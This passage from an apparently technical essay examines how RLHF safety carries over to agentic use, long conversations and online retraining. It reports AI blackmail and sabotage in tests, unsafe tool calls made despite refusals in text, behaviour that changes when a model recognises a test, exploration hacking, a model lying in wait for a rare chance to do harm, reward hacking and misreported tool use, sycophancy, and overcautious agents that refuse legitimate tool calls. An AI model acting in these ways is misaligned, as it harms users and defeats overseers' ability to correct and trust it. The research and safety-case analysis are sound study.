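### What reduced the misbehaviour

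The obvious remedy was to train on dilemmas like those in the tests. The researchers generated thousands of them and kept only responses in which the model behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well helped far more:

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
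| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice data consist entirely of chats in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks the model what to do. The model gives a considered answer, which Claude then rewrites to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Most of the benefit disappears without this rewrite.

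Training on dilemmas like the tests can also make low test scores poor evidence of how a model behaves on other prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Training on the advice data, by contrast, also improved results on a broader automated assessment of behaviour.

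The experiment closest to RLHF varied the prompts. In Anthropic's ordinary safety tasks, a user makes a harmful request, usually with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or only a short one. The researchers kept the users' messages but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present. Mixing these tasks with the ordinary ones still made behaviour on the agentic tests improve faster during training, a gain the researchers describe as small but significant. Since the tools and the system prompts changed together, we can't tell which mattered.

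Researchers also tried remedies before reinforcement learning. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the advantage persisted when models trained this way then went through reinforcement learning. This kind of training improves the reference policy, which raises the guarantee's floor even on prompts that RLHF never sees. No choice of β could do that.

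### Weak generalisation or a learned switch?

Prompt shift explains why good chat scores are poor evidence of how a model will behave in agentic tasks, but not what the model has learned to do in those tasks. Its good behaviour may be too weak to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Or it may have learned to behave differently in the two settings, taking care in conversation but completing the task by any means when it has tools.

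MacDiarmid and colleagues' model is the more plausible example of a policy that switches its behavior between settings. Its training had rewarded cheating on programming tasks and then good conduct in chat. A policy can score highly in both settings by behaving differently in each. The objective does not discourage this, because the closed form for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately.

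The evidence from Claude 4 mostly supports weak generalisation. If a switch had confined good behaviour to chat, we wouldn't expect three million tokens of chat to remove nearly all the misbehaviour with tools. The exception is a version of the sabotage test in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved significantly worse when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude. A name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable, so some of the good behaviour depended on a cue. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the cue explains only part of the failure.

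A cleaner test would compare the model's behaviour on the same requests with and without tools, first for the reference policy and then throughout RLHF. If safety training generalises weakly from chat to tool use, further chat training should also improve behaviour with tools, though by less. If the model has instead learned to switch behaviour when tools are present, chat behaviour would improve while behaviour with tools stayed the same or got worse. In that case, adding a useless tool to an ordinary chat would be enough to bring back the bad behaviour.

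### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (*Behavior Beyond Text*) ran part of this test on five finished open models in October 2026. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to the models both as a plain chat and with tools available. They used fixed rules, such as a check for a missing authorisation, to decide whether a tool call was unsafe.

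| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool use, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool use, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. A refusal in chat makes unsafe action less likely in every model, but only slightly for Qwen. Command-R's low rates don't reflect good judgement, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

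The researchers also averaged each model's internal activity over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a signal associated with refusal. With tools present, this signal was weaker in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls fairly well. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, the pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests was similar with and without tools, which looks like weak generalisation. In Llama and Command-R, the pattern differed substantially, as one might expect if those models treat tool use as a separate kind of situation.

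Raising the signal back to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, but almost always by stopping the model from using tools at all. The signal is only part of the explanation, and it's an imperfect measure of refusal, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful requests more often. The requests with tools also mentioned those tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Without results for the models' reference policies, the experiment can't show whether RLHF created the gap or only failed to close it.

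A model can refuse a request in its text while still making the forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases of this in all six leading models they tested, even when the models' instructions stressed safety. A reward model that scored only the text would give these responses high scores as good refusals. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that access to tools led to safety failures in models that had followed the rules in text.

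### Has broader training narrowed the gap?

Anthropic has used the methods in Kutasov and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the company's own tests of agentic dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result covers only their current tests, and they can't rule out harmful autonomous actions in other scenarios. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating, which is how MacDiarmid and colleagues' model came to misbehave.

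OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports progress as well. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra handles harmful requests more safely in agentic settings. These results show progress between two trained models, but they don't measure how much either model improves on its own reference policy.

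In the system card, OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness limits what such results can show about generalisation. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. This would be another learned difference in behaviour between contexts, and a more troublesome one, because tests of agentic behaviour can't reveal it if the model recognises them too.

Safety training for agents can also make them much less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after fine-tuning on examples of safe agentic behaviour. The model's score on a multi-turn tool-use test fell from 64% to 17% because it had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. An earlier evaluation of the same training data found little loss, but it used easier tasks. If the true reward includes getting legitimate work done, a model like this could be safer than its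 reference policy and still fall below the guaranteed floor.

### Long conversations

Safeguards can also weaken within chat. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

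The proof of the floor does not cover this kind of shift, because it assumes that both policies answer the same prompts. In a conversation their prompts differ, because each policy's prompt for the 51st response includes the 50 responses it has already written.

Suppose a model responds safely 98% of the time when all its earlier responses were safe, but only 30% of the time once any of them was unsafe. Its first response is safe 98% of the time, and its 51st only 55%. Safety training on single exchanges would include no conversations in which the model had already responded unsafely, so the 30% rate would have no effect on the training objective.

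Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured a decline of this sort in three open models, using a language model to play a persistent hostile user. Between 85% and 100% of first responses were safe, compared with 15% to 44% of 51st responses. These figures don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the study used only two harmful requests and one automated classifier, and few real users are so persistent. As the conversations went on, the classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer, while the responses kept getting worse. This is consistent with the model being influenced by its own earlier concessions, though a harmless-looking message can still serve a harmful aim.

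Responses can also get worse when nobody is attacking the model. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, and every other model's score also fell. The scores measure the quality of medical answers, and follow-up questions may be harder. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) finds that answers to simulated children often deteriorate over a conversation, even when a model scores well on single questions. Telling the model the child's age could improve its first answer but made no significant difference to the later drop.

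OpenAI followed its 2025 statement with an October report, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The following May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that training ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier messages had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates for these tests, so readers can't tell how many failures remained.

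The latest results show that such gains can partly reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, includes simulated conversations that adapt to the model's answers. In those about self-harm, 96.7% of the previous default model's responses complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate tripled. On the standard self-harm test, which scores only the final response, the two models scored 93.7% and 93.4%, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the change.

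These scores count individual responses, but users have whole conversations. If a conversation had 20 responses and failures were independent, 51% of conversations would be free of failures at the older model's rate and 12% at the newer one's. Failures probably cluster, which would leave more conversations free of them. OpenAI also made the simulated users adversarial and the cases hard. It saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in online experiments with the new model, and is still investigating why the two kinds of test disagree.

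## Continuing to train after deployment

Developers can't know in advance which prompts users will send, but they can log the prompts that arrive and train on them. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described when this could be enough to handle prompt shift. He called a situation *low-stakes* if a small number of a system's decisions can't do much harm, so that only its average behaviour over a long period matters. In such a situation, the system may do badly for a while when the prompts change, but retraining on the new prompts corrects it before the losses add up to much.

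In the earlier two-prompt example, a rare kind of prompt grew from 1% of training to 20% of deployment, and the learned policy fell 0.032 behind the reference policy. Suppose that after a week the developer has people label responses to the new prompts, then retrains the reward model and the policy. The new policy leads the reference by 0.06 on every kind of prompt. By the end of the second week, the developer's policies are ahead of the reference on average over the two weeks, and the first week's shortfall affects the average less as time passes.

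This recovery depends on the new labels. If the developer retrains only the policy, on the new prompts with the old reward model, the policy will keep giving the response that the reward model overrates, and the loss of 0.032 will recur every week.

### Regret

Theorists measure this kind of temporary loss by *regret*, the total reward by which a series of policies falls short of some comparator on the same prompts. If π_t is the policy in use at step t, x_t is the prompt that arrives and π_c is the comparator, then

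Regret(T) = Σ (average r* of π_c on x_t − average r* of π_t on x_t), summed over t = 1 to T

When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), gradient descent keeps regret below a constant times √T, whatever prompts arrive. The average shortfall per step therefore shrinks as 1/√T. With the reference policy as the comparator, this gives

**average reward of the policies in use ≥ average reward of π_ref − constant/√T**

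This bound has the same form as the RLHF floor, except that both averages are over the prompts users sent. It contains no prompt coefficient, so it stays finite even for kinds of prompt that were absent from the original training. But the loss of a neural network isn't convex, so nobody has proved such a bound for language models.

Retraining also takes time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this delay. If ρ is now the most harm a single decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, then with a perfect training objective, regret relative to an aligned system is of order ρk√T. The product ρk is roughly the damage possible between two updates, and a setting is low-stakes if this damage is small compared with everything at stake.

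Consider a service that answers ten million requests a day and retrains daily. If each request is a step, k is ten million, and the bound exceeds the worst possible loss for the first 27,000 years. Treating each day as one step gives a more useful bound. The average daily loss is then at most the worst possible daily loss times a constant, divided by the square root of the number of days. If the constant is 1, the bound after 100 days is about a tenth of the worst possible daily loss.

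These bounds assume that the training reward is correct. If training leaves the system wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, Buhl and colleagues expect regret of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term grows in proportion to the number of requests, so its average per request never shrinks. At ten million requests a day, an error rate of 0.1% means 10,000 errors a day, however long training continues.

A bound on regret limits the total loss but does not guarantee the quality of any single answer. A developer may reasonably accept the 10,000 daily errors if most are clumsy summaries, but if one error in 100,000 does irreversible harm, such harm occurs about every ten days.

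### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch one for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

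People may be unable to check such an agent's work directly, so the sketch replaces ordinary human comparisons with debate. Two AI debaters argue about whether an answer is correct, narrowing the dispute to ever smaller points. A judge, in practice a model that imitates human judges, decides the last point, and the winner gets the reward. The developer then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with a different policy.
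2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, online training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first three claims correspond to optimisation error, reward error and prompt shift, which are familiar problems in RLHF. The fourth has no counterpart in the RLHF guarantee, which doesn't cover the effects a bad response can have.

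Online training supports the third claim. Debaters examine every answer and action during deployment, and the developers update the models every k steps with the same reward as before. A specially trained version of the model also debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues write that their argument "does guarantee robustness to distribution shifts", which would make online training unnecessary. The word "not" is almost certainly missing. The footnote is about whether the argument counts as alignment or as control, which means keeping a system safe even if it is misaligned. In the same sentence as the quoted claim, they acknowledge that some outputs will be misaligned, which is a reason to call the argument control. The next sentence begins "On the other hand" and gives a reason to call it alignment,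 so a guarantee of robustness would belong there. The footnote ends by suggesting that stronger methods *might* provide robustness. In the main text, they warn that distribution shift could stop the trained models from playing their best strategies, and they introduce online training for that reason. The safety case therefore relies on correcting the effects of a shift after it happens.

The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. If a debater could make a strong counterargument but never did, training couldn't reward it, and the debater's score could level off as if it had reached the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the models aren't passing up substantial reward in this way. One idea is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward barely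 falls, it probably had no hidden weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas like this but say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

The second claim needs good human judgement. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but systematic ones won't. If judges tend to believe confident answers, further training will make the agent more confident on both old and new prompts. Buhl and colleagues limit the agent to questions about AI research partly because they expect less systematic bias there, and they still consider human input one of the hardest parts of the case. They don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind.

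The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes 30, and the agent performs 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, which gives an average of ten errors per run. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about one in four million. But an agent that makes no errors in 99 runs and 1,000 errors in the hundredth has the same average error rate. If we assume nothing about how errors cluster, we can conclude only that the chance of 30 or more in a run is at most one in three. Retraining during the run could cut a burst of errors short, but only if the updates come quickly enough.

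### Irreversible errors and rare opportunities

Retraining can't undo a catastrophe. If a single decision could destroy everything at stake, ρ becomes so large that the regret bound doesn't rule out that outcome. Buhl and colleagues respond by restricting the system until ρk is small, which is why their agent works offline and the developers erase its environment after each run. Much of the safety therefore comes from the setting, and an agent that needs access to live systems can't have the same protection.

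Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail when the stakes are high. One possible extension is to debate several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, so that training could correct some errors before they do harm. Buhl and colleagues expect this to solve only part of the problem. They also hope human judges miss severe errors less often than trivial ones. The tail guarantees discussed earlier address severe harm more directly, but they also depend on samples that may contain no example of it.

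A model might also behave well until it has a rare opportunity to do serious damage. If such an opportunity occurs once in ten million requests, a model that always takes it has an error rate of 0.00001%, far below a limit of 0.1%. Until then, the model behaves well on every prompt, so online training has nothing to correct, and the first informative example may arrive only after the harm is done. Such behaviour is an extreme form of the context-dependent behaviour found in agentic tests.

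Frequent retraining makes it harder for a model to misbehave in small ways, because developers can correct each attempt. But a model that waits for a dangerous situation before misbehaving avoids this correction, so developers would need to find such situations before the model meets them in use. Buhl and colleagues hope for methods of eliciting "bad contexts", meaning inputs on which the model would act differently, and suggest that developers could use them to build training data that resemble deployment. Such a method would also help to detect exploration hacking, so much of their argument depends on it.

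### Slow labels and fast substitutes

If experts take a month to label new responses, the system makes decisions for a month before the labels can improve it. User behaviour provides a much faster signal. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. It needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' interactions with the current version and releases an update about every five hours. Training on recent interactions almost eliminates prompt shift, because the training prompts come from the same users as the deployment prompts.

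Errors in the reward remain. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Cursor reported that models learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. The measured gains for Composer 1.5 were modest, with edits surviving 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%.

A quick signal can also be ambiguous. A new autocomplete model from Cursor made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming they did the same amount of work. They probably benefited from fewer interruptions, but the acceptance rate alone makes the improvement look larger. It also can't reflect a bug discovered six months later. Waiting for such evidence would make the reward more accurate but k much larger.

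### Policies that shape their own training data

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. If developers keep retraining the reward model on the latest policy's responses, the policy affects which of the reward model's errors are discovered. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model adapts to the data the policy produces.

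A change in the policy then affects its learned reward by changing both the responses that the current reward model scores and the data used to train the next one. Gauthier and colleagues call the second effect *parameter steering*. Standard training ignores it and treats the current reward model as permanent.

The effect is easiest to see if labellers give scores instead of choosing between responses. When developers train the reward model on one response, using squared error and a small learning rate η, its learned reward changes by about

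−η·(r̂ − r*)·‖∇r̂‖²

where ‖∇r̂‖² measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. If r̂ is 0.9, r* is 0.5 and η‖∇r̂‖² is 0.25, the score falls by 0.1. A policy that anticipates this fall has less reason to choose the overrated response. The method that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an adjustable multiple of the anticipated change to the reward.

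Ordinary retraining with accurate labels can solve the problem by lowering the overrated score, if the reward model is able to learn the correction. But a reward model too simple to represent the true reward may correct one error by creating another, which the policy then exploits. Gauthier and colleagues call this cycle *alignment collapse*. In simulations with a known true reward, standard training moved towards the best response and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model had too little capacity, and a larger one could substantially improve standard training.

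They also tested FPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 rounds of training. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. A frozen Llama model stood in for the human labellers. Another language model then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
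|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| FPO with estimated errors, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The first version used the stand-in labeller's preferences to calculate the correction for each candidate response, so it chose responses using information that standard training lacked. The second version estimated the reward model's errors from the change between its last two checkpoints, which a developer could do in practice. Its advantage is small, at 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win, and nearly half the comparisons were ties. The experiment updated only the reward model's final layer, so the reward model had little room to learn from new labels. The comparisons are between training methods, so they don't show whether standard training made the policy worse than the model it started from.

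A foresighted policy isn't necessarily safe. The exact formula gives a response a bonus if labelling it would make the next reward model score the policy's responses higher overall, whether those higher scores are deserved or a new error. The versions of FPO in the experiments avoid much of this problem because their correction is based on how training on a response changes that response's own score.

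### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward that comes from real users can encourage harmful behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

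Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

The reward caused this failure. Prompt shift can't explain it, because the A/B test used prompts from real users. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once user ratings carry more than a third of the weight. Collecting ratings from a hundred million more users would make the 0.5 and 0.9 rating scores more precise but wouldn't change that threshold.

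The A/B test couldn't provide an independent check either, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the training reward, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. The new model may well have beaten the old one if r* means users' immediate approval, as the RLHF guarantee would suggest, but it probably did worse if r* means what serves users over time.

OpenAI gave two slightly different explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the company withdrew the update, attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In the later account, OpenAI says that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, so we don't know how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

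The release began on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. This is roughly how low-stakes reasoning is supposed to work, since OpenAI noticed the error and removed it within five days. Restoring an earlier policy is also faster than retraining, and that policy's behaviour is already known. But OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, and restoring the old model didn't help anyone who had already acted on the new model's bad advice.

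OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and committing to block releases over behavioural concerns even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is probably closer to the true reward but takes longer to observe.

User reactions can also be useful without serving as a reward. OpenAI has described using AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. It does not train the model to improve users' mood. A model trained on that signal could learn to keep people cheerful while misleading them, and the signal would then no longer help detect the problem.

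### Testing new models on real conversations

Developers can also use deployment prompts to test a model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A grading model counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about using tools. After release, the researchers apply the same grading model to the new model's real conversations to check how accurately the test predicted its misbehaviour.

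For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. When the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the subset of these cases that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. OpenAI reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

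For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Many rates had barely changed, which favours that assumption. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

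To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. Comparing the two sets of responses isolates the effect of prompt shift, which alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5 times. Most of the calculator-hacking error therefore came from differences between the simulation and the real product. This is one of the few direct measurements of prompt shift's effect on a deployed model, and the effect was moderate. But both models served the same kind of chat user, and the sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attachments. Williams and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

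Using real conversations also makes tests harder for a model to detect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change the outside world, so testing an unreleased model with live tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When this model had only limited information, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The test used internal coding sessions for which OpenAI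 had kept the full state of the code. Other developers may not have such records for their own agents.

Simulating deployment doesn't solve the problem that OpenAI had with GPT-4o. The sycophantic model had already answered real prompts in the A/B test, so a simulation would have helped only if a grader measured sycophancy or an audit flagged it as a fault. The simulation's automated audit searches for new kinds of misbehaviour, and in retrospect it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, and a fairly common one.

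OpenAI says that its experiments also can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with ten million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would occur nearly 50 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This could reveal rare failures that past conversations might trigger, but not failures that arise from a new ability and that no past conversation would trigger.
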